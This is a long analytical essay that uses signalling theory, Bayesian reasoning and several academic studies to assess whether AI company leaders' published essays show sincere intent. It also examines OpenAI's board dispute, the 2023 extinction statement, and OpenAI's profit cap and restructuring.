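If insincere companies can make the same statements as easily as sincere ones, a reader can look for signals that are harder to send. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how this works when employers can't see how productive an applicant will be. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 each and the other produces 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so getting enough education raises a worker's wage by 1. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

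If the employer asks for 1.5 units of education, the less productive workers would give up 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get it. The more productive workers would give up only 0.75, so they do. The employer can therefore tell the groups apart, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works, because both groups would meet a lower one and neither would meet a higher one.

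For an AI company, the reward is trust, which may bring lighter rules, easier recruitment and more customers. A signal separates sincere companies from insincere ones when the reward justifies sending it only for the sincere ones. Spence stressed that if the signal isn't less of a burden for the group it is meant to identify, everyone makes the same choice and the signal is worthless. A large safety budget, for example, may only show that a company is rich. Delaying a product is a better candidate, because both kinds of company lose the same sales but the sincere one also values the reduction in risk, so it loses less overall.

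Spence deliberately left reputation out of his signalling model, because job seekers are in the market too rarely to build one. He remarked that his own readers faced a signalling problem, and that if they expected him to be in the "essay market" repeatedly, they could suppose he was reporting his results accurately to protect his future credibility. Altman and Amodei publish essays repeatedly, so their reputations give them some reason to be careful, provided that readers go back and check the earlier essays.

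### How far to change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives rough numbers for this. Suppose there is an even chance that a firm is sincere, meaning that it would accept a real loss of revenue to reduce danger to other people. If 95 percent of sincere firms and 80 percent of insincere ones would publish an essay about responsible AI, the probability that a firm which publishes one is sincere is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent. If 60 percent of sincere firms and 10 percent of insincere ones would take some costly act, such as delaying a profitable product, the probability that a firm which does so is sincere is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.10), or about 86 percent.

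| What the reader observes | Sincere firms | Insincere firms | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes an essay | 95% | 80% | 54% | 23% |
| Publishes no essay | 5% | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| Takes the costly act | 60% | 10% | 86% | 60% |
| Doesn't take the costly act | 40% | 90% | 31% | 10% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The high figure for insincere firms is plausible, though. Alexander recalled that Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud, had released many well-written statements about the good he would do. With these figures, a reader would learn more from a company's silence than from an essay. Once most companies publish such essays, readers expect them, and only a company without one stands out.

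The share of sincere firms that take the costly act is 60 percent rather than 100 because competition may keep some of them from acting. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes AI development as a collective action problem, in which well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices while their competitors do without them. A firm that fails to act may therefore still be sincere, so the belief in the last row falls to 31 percent and not to zero.

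### Four kinds of costly signal

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, applied these ideas to AI. They wrote the report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and were mainly concerned with governments that might misread one another's intentions. They defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down. That is broader than Spence's definition, in which the sender pays whatever happens later. They distinguished four mechanisms:

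- **Tying hands:** the sender makes a public commitment in front of an audience, for example to test and evaluate its AI models.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender accepts the cost from the start, as with licensing requirements or large investments in testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** the sender commits itself to paying in the future, for example through continuing verification of its AI systems or an accounting of the chips in its data centres.
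- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays up front but can offset the cost over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Most company essays could be evidence of intent only by tying the company's hands, that is, by making it harmful for the company to break its word. This works only if the audience notices when the company backs down and penalizes it, and none of the main commitments of 2023 came with a stated penalty. Spending that the company can recover is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that engineers understand better may also be a better product, and an insincere company would invest in it too. If licensing would burden small competitors more than the company proposing it, the proposal may be an attempt at regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Verification by outsiders over several years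 is harder to fake than any of these, but it is also the hardest to provide in an essay.

### The GPT-4 system card and the delay of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* compared two attempts by AI companies to do more than make statements. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document describing the model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the card had failed as a wider signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to provoke, a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. They classed the delay as an installment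 cost because Anthropic was giving up future revenue.

The comparison is useful but somewhat hard on OpenAI. OpenAI says it spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, which is also a delay. It also hadn't meant ChatGPT as a statement about safety; people inside the company reportedly saw it as a low-key research preview. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* allows for this, warning that not all signals are intentional.

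The delay of Claude is even better evidence of intent than the card. A company risks little by publishing a frank document, which may please business customers who want to know what they are buying. Holding back a finished chatbot in 2022 meant giving up the position that ChatGPT then took. In February 2026, NDTV reported, Amodei said that Anthropic had feared setting off a race and that it lost the market lead by waiting. This is his account of his own motives, given long afterwards, and a young company might have had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of computing power or doubts about the product. But few outsiders knew that Claude existed when Anthropic held it back, and a company that only wanted to look careful would have publicized the delay.

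Anthropic repeated the gesture in April 2026, this time with an audience. It published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because it could attack computer systems. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology companies so that they could strengthen their defences first. The company again gave up sales, but it also got worldwide publicity for having built something too powerful to sell, and an insincere company might think the publicity worth the lost sales. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raises the cynical question of why Anthropic released its Fable model at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Stratechery considers the company's behaviour understandable and only its justification unique. A reader who began with even odds that Anthropic was sincere,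 and who thought 30 percent of insincere firms would do the same rather than 10, would end at 67 percent instead of 86.

### The quarrel over *Decoding Intentions*

Toner was a member of OpenAI's board when the report appeared in October 2023. Futurism, drawing on the *New York Times*, describes an email in which Altman reprimanded her and said the report put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New Yorker* article, Altman then spoke to the other directors one at a time about replacing her. When the directors compared what he had told them, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative, and considered the discussions a normal boardroom debate.

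The board dismissed Altman in November. He was back within five days, and Toner left the board. The directors had grievances besides the report about signalling. Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* presents the report as one of several conflicts, along with a promotion that Ilya Sutskever, a director and leading researcher, took as a slight. Toner said in 2024 that the press had overplayed the report and that the directors had already been seriously discussing dismissing Altman because they could no longer believe what he told them.

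OpenAI disputes her version. Bret Taylor, who led the board after the crisis, said that a law firm had reviewed the events and cleared Altman, and that over 95 percent of employees had asked for his return, according to *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024). Toner repeated her main complaints in video testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the Daily Journal, she said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the court was not deciding whether Altman had been honest with his board.

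Whoever is right, Altman evidently believed that a think-tank report could damage OpenAI in the eyes of a regulator. This suggests that the reputational harm in these models is real for his company. Toner also had more to lose by criticizing OpenAI than an academic without a board seat would have, so readers can reasonably give her criticism more weight.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

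The one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Altman and Amodei signed in May 2023, is harder to judge as evidence of intent. It doesn't say who should act, so it is a proposal rather than a promise, and signing it took a few seconds. Yet it is odd for executives to say publicly that their industry might kill everyone, and people have argued ever since about why they did.

One explanation for these warnings is marketing. The writer Brian Chau, whom Alexander quotes, reasoned that nobody believes a company that calls itself exciting and innovative, but that a company saying its products might take over the world sounds self-critical and gets the same point across. Others suspect that the executives wanted to distract from the harm AI was already doing, or to obtain rules that would hold back their competitors. Critics on the left popularized these arguments, and the Republicans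 Ted Cruz and JD Vance later took up versions of them.

Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* tested in late 2024 whether talk of extinction is good for business by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said. If it is, they should all have been doing it. Musk was the only one who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Nadella told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Huang compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped.

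There were exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the statement, and so did Bill Gates, though he had held no formal role there since 2020. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, acknowledged that humanity might lose control of the technology. Nadella had said in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and that companies should begin with uses in which humans are unquestionably in charge.

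This is good evidence that the technology industry as a whole did not invent the danger to sell its products. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to fund something they haven't built yet and may gain from making it sound immensely powerful, even frightening. Microsoft and Amazon sell established products to cautious customers, so they have every reason to sound calm. Both the executives who warned of danger and those who offered reassurance may have been saying what suited them.

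The timing of a statement is better evidence of intent. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI existed and when he had no AI model to advertise, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, and just before his dismissal in November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. If he had been using fear to sell a product, he would hardly have stopped once he had one. A cynic can answer that OpenAI needed the fear only to attract its first investors and engineers, and that it became a liability when legislators began to take it seriously. But that doesn't explain the 2015 post, and it fits Amodei badly, since he wrote about the dangers again at great length in 2026, when Anthropic had no trouble raising money. Obsolete also quotes an unnamed employee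 of one of the companies, who had discussed the matter privately with many of the people involved and thought their concern was usually genuine.

The signatures probably reflect what Altman and Amodei believed, but they are weak evidence of what either man intended to do about it. A chief executive may sincerely fear a technology and still build it as fast as possible because he expects someone worse to build it otherwise. Signing required almost nothing of the leaders of AI laboratories, whether or not they were sincere, so a signature should hardly change a reader's estimate of how a company will behave when caution would hurt its business. It does give critics something to quote if the company later dismisses the danger.

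### Care promised for later

Alexander illustrates this gap between belief and conduct by comparing OpenAI to an oil company that promises to behave well later. His imaginary company expresses no regret for the past and plans no change in the present. Until climate change officially counts as a threat, the company will keep selling oil whether or not it means what it says, so an observer can't tell if it is sincere.

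The delay also does harm. Alexander pointed out that even a harmless chatbot can speed up the whole field and leave less time for research on controlling later systems. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043. After the following year's advances, they moved their estimate to 2031, which left researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected they had overreacted.

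Alexander himself set out the best reply to his argument, and it goes further than OpenAI's own case for gradual release. Suppose that a careful company is two years ahead of its careless competitors and can use that lead only once. If it slows down now, safety researchers get two more years with weak models, from which they can learn little about dangerous ones, whereas if it slows down just before dangerous systems appear, they get two years with the models that matter most. A sincere company would then race today in order to pause later, and its present speed would not be evidence of bad faith. Alexander also argued that fast research now might use up the easy improvements in method, so that later progress would depend on building ever larger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. He added that a frightening but limited accident might persuade governments to act, and that it would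 be better for this to happen five years before the real danger than five months before it.

This reply works for an AI company, though it wouldn't for an oil company, because pumping oil faster doesn't make the climate safer. But it depends on a lasting lead, which Alexander doubted any company would have. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. He has been right so far. By the summer of 2026, even a free Chinese model was of frontier quality, and no company had a lead of anything like two years. The safety researchers he spoke to also said they already had as much work as they could handle with existing systems. The plan also requires a company that has competed as hard as it can for years to give up its advantage when it is worth most.

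A company that intends to follow this plan can show it in advance by letting someone else decide when the moment has come. Alexander suggested that the oil company could make a legally binding promise to change course when warming passes 1.5 degrees, which would be at least some evidence of intent. He still welcomed OpenAI's essay, and set himself a reminder for 1 March 2024 to check whether it "ever went anywhere".

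## How the essays are worded and whom they reach

An essay can influence people whether or not its author is sincere. Three academic studies, all critical, examine how AI company leaders, or one of the companies, write. The studies cover only the texts, and the evidence about readers, which comes from other sources, is much thinner.

### Scores for fourteen texts

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to measure how far the people who run and finance AI treat technology as the answer to society's problems. "Techno-supremacy doctrine" is his term for excessive trust in technology, such as the belief that AI tutors alone can fix unequal schooling. He listed 19 executives and investors with power over how the world funds, builds and uses AI, and collected 32 texts they had published since 2017. From these he chose 14, two by each of the seven people who had written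 most on the subject.

Altman and Amodei are among the seven. Nadella and Huang are on the list of 19, but the final selection contains nothing by either, so the results don't show how the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia write. The selection contains two texts by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, but he published both before joining the company in 2024.

Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences. A sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to everyone counts for the doctrine, and a sentence proposing a law or another non-technical remedy counts against it. He counted the labels per thousand words and gave double weight to those he considered central. A text's adherence score is its points for the doctrine minus its points against. Its balance score is the smaller of the two totals divided by their sum, so it ranges from 0 for a completely one-sided text to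 0.5 for an evenly split one.

In his own example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress and four that overrate efficiency, or three and two per thousand words. The first kind counts double, so the text earns 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. The way the author answers concerns about AI adds 2 points, for a total of 10. If the points against come to 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. The imaginary author favors technology but gives the other side a fair amount of space.

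The typical text was moderately favourable to the doctrine and rather one-sided, but the authors differed widely. Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" were among the most favourable. The manifesto ran to 5,152 words, according to Axios' *Shield your eyes* (2025). Amodei's prepared remarks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 leaned heavily against the doctrine and were also quite one-sided.

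In ten of the 14 texts, the author both promised a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable source of progress. Together, these claims make AI look both desirable and unstoppable, which leaves the reader little to decide. Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged no concerns. In the other 13 texts, the author acknowledged some risk, then justified it, played it down or offered a solution, often a technical one. Zuckerberg did something similar in his August 2026 essay. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as writing that with every great advance "there is fear that people will be left behind", and that each time humanity has come out more prosperous.

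Writers who raise a problem usually offer an answer, so this pattern is not a fault in itself. The scoring is also harsh, because a technical remedy counts double in favour of the doctrine even when the problem is technical. A company that proposed a better way to stop its models from misbehaving would raise its score. A rebuttal also counts in favour of the doctrine, whether or not it is correct. A high score therefore shows that a text is enthusiastic about technology, which doesn't make it wrong.

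Pérez-Urbina also found that the texts changed after ChatGPT was launched. The most extreme texts in both directions date from late 2023 onwards, and five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. He attributed the rise to technical breakthroughs, heavy investment in AI, rivalry with China and a reaction against the safety debate of early 2023.

That history is plausible, but 14 texts can't establish it. Only Google's Sundar Pichai and the investor Vinod Khosla have one text from before ChatGPT and one from after, and both became more favourable. Altman's two texts appeared two months apart, in July and September 2024, and the first was a newspaper article about whether democracies or autocracies would control AI, so the difference may come from the occasion. Pérez-Urbina cautions against reading such differences as changes of conviction. He also found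 that four of the five texts most dismissive of concerns came after ChatGPT, but so did ten of all 14 texts, and chance alone would put three or four of any five there. He doesn't report having a second person label the sentences, so it is unclear whether someone else would have arrived at the same scores.

### Altman and Amodei side by side

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) closely reads two essays. Altman published "The Intelligence Age" on 23 September 2024, and Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", which is at least ten times as long, that October. Barkett argues that both essays make the same four moves.

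Barkett calls the first "self-exemption", in which the author rejects the role of prophet and then plays it. Amodei wrote that he was often "turned off" by AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, then predicted cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. The example from Altman is weaker, because his remark that AI "will not be an entirely positive story" admits a risk but doesn't reject the role of prophet.

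"Teleological naturalization" means presenting the results of people's choices as the course of history. Altman wrote that technology had carried humanity from the Stone Age through farming and industry towards an Intelligence Age. He summed up decades of research as "deep learning worked", leaving out the people who chose to fund it. Amodei wrote that AI would sooner bring about the rule of law and democracy, where he said humanity "was already headed".

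Altman and Amodei also made concessions that left their forecasts intact, which Barkett calls "qualified acknowledgment". Altman acknowledged that AI would change jobs, but added that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Amodei listed five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of the physical world and the need for data, but still expected 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

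The last move, "implicit indispensability", makes a company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Neither man mentioned competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" sometimes meant humanity and sometimes the company. Amodei explained that he didn't want to sound like a propagandist, and he named Anthropic only twice. Barkett counts even this restraint as part of the move, because a reader who wants the future Amodei describes will conclude that a company like Anthropic has to build it.

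OpenAI and Anthropic compete, differ in their attitude to risk and have good reasons to sound different. Their leaders do differ in style; in Barkett's words, "Altman is a prophet; Amodei is a scientist." But they make the same moves, so Barkett infers that these come at least partly from the position the two firms share, and not only from their leaders' personalities. Both firms are unelected and are building something of enormous consequence that few outsiders understand, and such essays make their authority seem natural. If that is right, requiring companies to disclose more would achieve little. Barkett would prefer public forums where they had to argue openly as businesses with their own interests.

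This is a large conclusion to draw from two essays. Barkett admits that imitation may explain part of the resemblance and that there is no comparable company whose leader writes differently. Amodei could have read Altman's essay before finishing his own. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, so the two companies' cultures are less independent than the argument requires.

Pérez-Urbina's results offer a rough test of whether the position of these two firms produces the moves. If it does, people elsewhere should make them less often. Ten of Pérez-Urbina's 14 texts pair utopia with inevitability, which is close to Barkett's second move. Altman and Amodei wrote only four of the 14, so other people, mostly investors and executives of other companies, must have written at least six of the ten. This fits the broader idea that people with a large stake in AI tend to write about it this way,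 but not Barkett's narrower claim, which covers only frontier firms that stress safety and speak to policymakers.

Amodei's wording changed while he held the same position. He was running Anthropic when he gave the 2023 remarks that scored so heavily against the doctrine, when he wrote "Machines of Loving Grace" a year later, and when he turned to the dangers of AI in January 2026. The most obvious change was in his subject. An essay on what AI could achieve if all goes well is bound to sound hopeful, so the subject probably explains the wording at least as much as his position does.

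The two scholars also disagree about "Machines of Loving Grace" itself. Pérez-Urbina classed it as "benign techno-optimism", because Amodei tempered his hopes by questioning whether progress was inevitable and by proposing remedies that were not mainly technical. Barkett thought the concessions only made the forecast more persuasive. On that reading, almost any concession counts against an author, since a short one looks dismissive and a long one looks like a bid for credibility. But Barkett also offers a test that readers can apply to any of these essays, which is whether a concession narrows the claims that follow it.

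Faisal Hoque draws a distinction in Fast Company that helps in assessing claims that AI is inevitable. In a weak sense it is, because the knowledge and the existing systems won't disappear, and almost nobody disputes this. The strong sense covers superintelligence, vast data centres and rapid adoption across the economy, all of which still depend on people's choices. Hoque compares AI to nuclear power. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted more than 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but in March 2026 there were 96, even though people still knew how to build them. Amodei has since acted as if strong inevitability were false. He had called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but in September 2026 he asked for a slowdown.

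### OpenAI's vocabulary

The third study, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), covers 454 web articles and papers that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of the 424 web articles, or 3.8 percent, contained the word "ethics" or a relative of it. For 2024, the researchers counted seven mentions of ethics, against 386 of risk and 687 of safety. The article that used the word most announced that OpenAI had hired a compliance officer, and the word appeared in his previous job title at Uber.

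OpenAI used the word "ethics" more often when it wrote for academics. The word appeared in 31 of 180 research publications (17 percent), and two of the three papers that used it most had co-authors from outside the company. The labels on OpenAI's website often didn't match the content. Of the 52 research articles filed under "Ethics & Safety", only seven mentioned ethics in the text. OpenAI also changed the label on Altman's "Planning for AGI and beyond" from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

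Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, and that this favours technical staff and compliance over questions of justice and the people AI affects. They call the result ethics-washing, which means using ethical language for reputation without accepting any real constraint.

The counts support only part of this. OpenAI's web articles didn't mention ethics at all from 2015 to 2018, and the count peaked at seven in 2024, so the company had hardly any ethics vocabulary to drop. The figures are yearly totals, not adjusted for how much OpenAI published. Most of the tracked words became much more frequent in 2023, which suggests that much of the rise in "safety" came from OpenAI publishing more articles. Counting a word also doesn't measure attention to its subject. In the researchers' data, "policy" peaked in 2017 because engineers use it for the rule by which an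 AI system chooses its actions.

The study is more useful as a warning about the word "safety", which OpenAI's articles have used for the prevention of catastrophe, product testing, security committees and compliance. When a leader writes that safety comes first, the reader has to work out from the rest of the text which of these the leader means.

### Who reads the essays

No reliable readership figures seem to exist, so the evidence of whom the essays reach comes from public responses and observers' opinions. It is strongest for leaders of rival companies. When Hassabis proposed a standards body in July 2026, Altman and Nadella publicly praised the idea, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *AI CEOs*, Oreskovic (2026) called Amodei's statement on open weights later that month a "quasi-response" to the letter Huang had shared a few days before.

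Wahba (2026), in *Tech CEOs are writing 6,500-word manifestos. Who's actually reading?*, concluded that the leaders write for one another, in a "closed loop" of founders, investors and the reporters who cover them. He compared them unfavourably with the investor Warren Buffett, who drafted his long annual letters as if he were explaining the business to his sisters. Buffett knew who his readers were, and had decades of results behind him before he asked for their time. Wahba gives no data on readers to support his opinion, and the essays reach more people outside that group than he suggests.

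Employees take part in the debate too. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 people who work at frontier laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to help create international tools for slowing AI development, Axios reported. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it. Amodei signed it and made his own call for a slowdown about six weeks later. The dates don't show that his staff persuaded him, but employees can influence executives as well as be influenced by them.

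The authors seem to want most to reach government officials, but an essay's effect on officials is especially hard to isolate. Altman was in Washington the week of the petition, and his meetings with the administration were mainly about a preview of Astra, a powerful model OpenAI had not yet released. An official who changed her mind that week might have been responding to the preview. The essays may also follow policy as much as they shape it. Axios notes that during the five weeks when Hassabis, Altman and Amodei published their views on regulation, the government twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to frontier models.

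A leader's choice of outlet suggests who the intended reader is. Battelle (2026) observed in *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* that Amodei posts on his own site, that Nadella had posted his latest long text on X, and that Zuckerberg published in the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper reaches investors and politicians who would not visit a chief executive's personal site, but it is a less obvious place to reassure people worried about a data centre in their town.

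### Explanations for the rush of 2026

Slashdot's *Why Are Big Tech CEOs Writing Long Manifestos About AI?* reproduces part of an August 2026 BBC report that asked outsiders why so many leaders were writing manifestos. The economics blogger Noah Smith thought the leaders feel they are living through a decisive moment and have a duty to steer it. Rob Lalka, a business professor at Tulane University, said instead that the leaders were trying to answer growing public anger about jobs and the environment with a more hopeful story.

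Others emphasize business reasons for the essays. Dan Wang of Columbia Business School told Wahba that the companies have to explain why AI can be useful even before they start selling products. Griffin and Wagner (2026) see the essays as a way for each company to establish its place in the field, in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*. The communications specialist Patrick Riccards attributed the essays to vanity, with five or six chief executives competing over whose essay is bigger.

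Public anger explains Zuckerberg's August essay well, since he proposed ways to share AI's gains with sceptics, including people who live near data centres. Amodei's warnings fit that explanation poorly because they give frightened readers more to fear. Riccards's joke has some truth to it, since Zuckerberg's essay was ten times as long as the one he had published a year earlier. But vanity could be a motive at any time, so it doesn't explain why the texts appeared when they did. The release of a free Chinese model of frontier quality and the government's plans for reviewing new systems explain the timing better.

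Commentators have disagreed most about the darker texts. In *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, Merchant (2026) argued that talk of extinction was crowding out other views of AI and leaving Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied to such critics that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future.

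The survey doesn't refute Merchant's point about who profits, because a warning can be sincere and still be good for business. To judge a particular essay, a reader would need to look at what the author proposes to do about the danger and whether the proposal would benefit his own company.

### Whether the essays change anyone's mind

Observers doubt that the essays persuade the general public. Lalka said that many of the reasons for optimism had yet to appear, and Wahba thought a 6,500-word manifesto was unlikely to win over people who already distrust large technology companies. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, mocked executives for believing that more cheerful messages would overcome the public's dislike of AI. Describing AI better won't help much if people object to what it is doing to their jobs or their town.

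All of this is informed guesswork, because no published experiment appears to have tested how an essay by Altman, Amodei or any of the other leaders affects its readers. Pérez-Urbina and Barkett both say that such work remains to be done.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured people's views on AI before and after they read a packet of texts. Some packets described AI systems in human terms and others avoided this, while one group read articles about severe risks to society, to check whether a single sitting could shift opinion at all. The experiment tested the effect of wording, but not whether it matters that the words come from a chief executive. The same method could test that by giving two groups the same essay, one with Altman's name on it and one with an unknown professor's. The result would still apply only to people who were asked to read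 the essay, and most of the public will never read it.

Surveys can't establish whether the essays changed public opinion. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used answers from American adults to examine whether trust in AI companies, among other attitudes, predicts support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. Such a correlation can help forecast the politics of AI, but it doesn't show whether an essay affected people's trust, which may come from liking the companies' products, owning their shares or trusting business in general. A fall in support for AI after an essay would be just as hard to interpret, because other events could have caused it. For example, Meta had already cut about 8,000 jobs while reorganising around AI when Zuckerberg published his August essay.

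Financial markets look more promising, because share prices react within minutes. An economist could compare a company's share price after an essay with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market. Nobody seems to have published such a study of these essays, and one would be difficult to do. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded when their leaders wrote the best-known ones. Meta is, but Zuckerberg's article in the *Wall Street Journal* came out on 28 July 2026, the day before the company reported its quarterly results, and investors were looking for more concrete information than his philosophy. A week earlier, as Oreskovic recalled, Google's share price had dropped sharply when the company raised its spending forecast and revealed that it was spending more cash than it brought in.

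## Checking the promises to share AI's benefits

A promise to share the gains from AI is easier to check than an essay's effect on its readers. A forecast that AI will make the world richer may come true without anybody keeping a promise, but sharing the gains means that money, shares or services reach people who wouldn't otherwise get them. To check the promise, a reader can look for the mechanism that is supposed to deliver them, find out who can change it, and see whether it still exists.

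"Planning for AGI and beyond" is a good place to begin because it named actual mechanisms. OpenAI presented its profit cap partly "as a way to share the benefits with society". The governing nonprofit could override commercial interests, cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it, and sponsor "the world's most comprehensive UBI experiment". (UBI, or universal basic income, is a regular payment to everyone without conditions.)

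### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI capped investors' returns in 2019, when it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The subsidiary's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Any returns above the limit would go to the nonprofit.

An investor with a $10 million stake could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If the stake would have paid $10 billion without a cap, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $9 billion. If it paid $200 million, an excellent result by ordinary standards, the investor would keep all of it. The table compares the nonprofit's share under the cap with a flat 26 percent of the same payout, because the nonprofit received a 26 percent stake when OpenAI abolished the cap in 2025.

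| Total payout on a $10 million stake | Investor's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million (20-fold) | $200 million | $0 | $52 million |
| $1 billion (100-fold) | $1 billion | $0 | $260 million |
| $2 billion (200-fold) | $1 billion | $1 billion | $520 million |
| $10 billion (1,000-fold) | $1 billion | $9 billion | $2.6 billion |

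The two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount when the stake pays about 135 times the original investment. The nonprofit does better with the plain share below that point and with the cap above it. The real terms were more complicated because different investors had different caps. But the example shows that the nonprofit gave up most of the gains from an extreme success, the case Altman's essay was about, in return for a share of any success.

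### Why OpenAI abolished the cap

OpenAI originally proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business entirely, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed for changes. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and credited talks with both offices and with civic leaders. When the restructuring took effect that October, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

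Altman explained the change in a letter to employees. He wrote that making AI available to all of humanity would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps trillions. He said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also argued that a nonprofit with ordinary shares would have more to spend on areas such as health, education and science.

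The point about money is persuasive, because investors who can buy uncapped shares in a competitor have little reason to accept capped ones. The point about competition is weaker, because OpenAI had also meant the cap to discourage reckless releases, which competition makes more tempting. And if competition had made hundredfold returns unlikely, investors would have lost little to the cap and had less reason to want it removed. Microsoft gained directly, because the returns on its stake, which is slightly larger than the Foundation's, are no longer capped.

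Removing the cap didn't break a promise, because OpenAI had described the cap in 2023 without promising to keep it. But Altman did promise in his letter that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit that "oversees and controls the for-profit", and added, "That will not change."

### What the Foundation owns and gives away

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's *Our structure* calls the extra equity "significant" but gives no number. The warrant does a little of what the cap used to do, because it gives the nonprofit more only if the company succeeds enormously.

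According to a tax filing, the OpenAI Foundation held $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. It had started that year with about $14 million on hand and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This is a vast sum for medical research, but divided equally among 8 billion people, it would come to only about $21 each.

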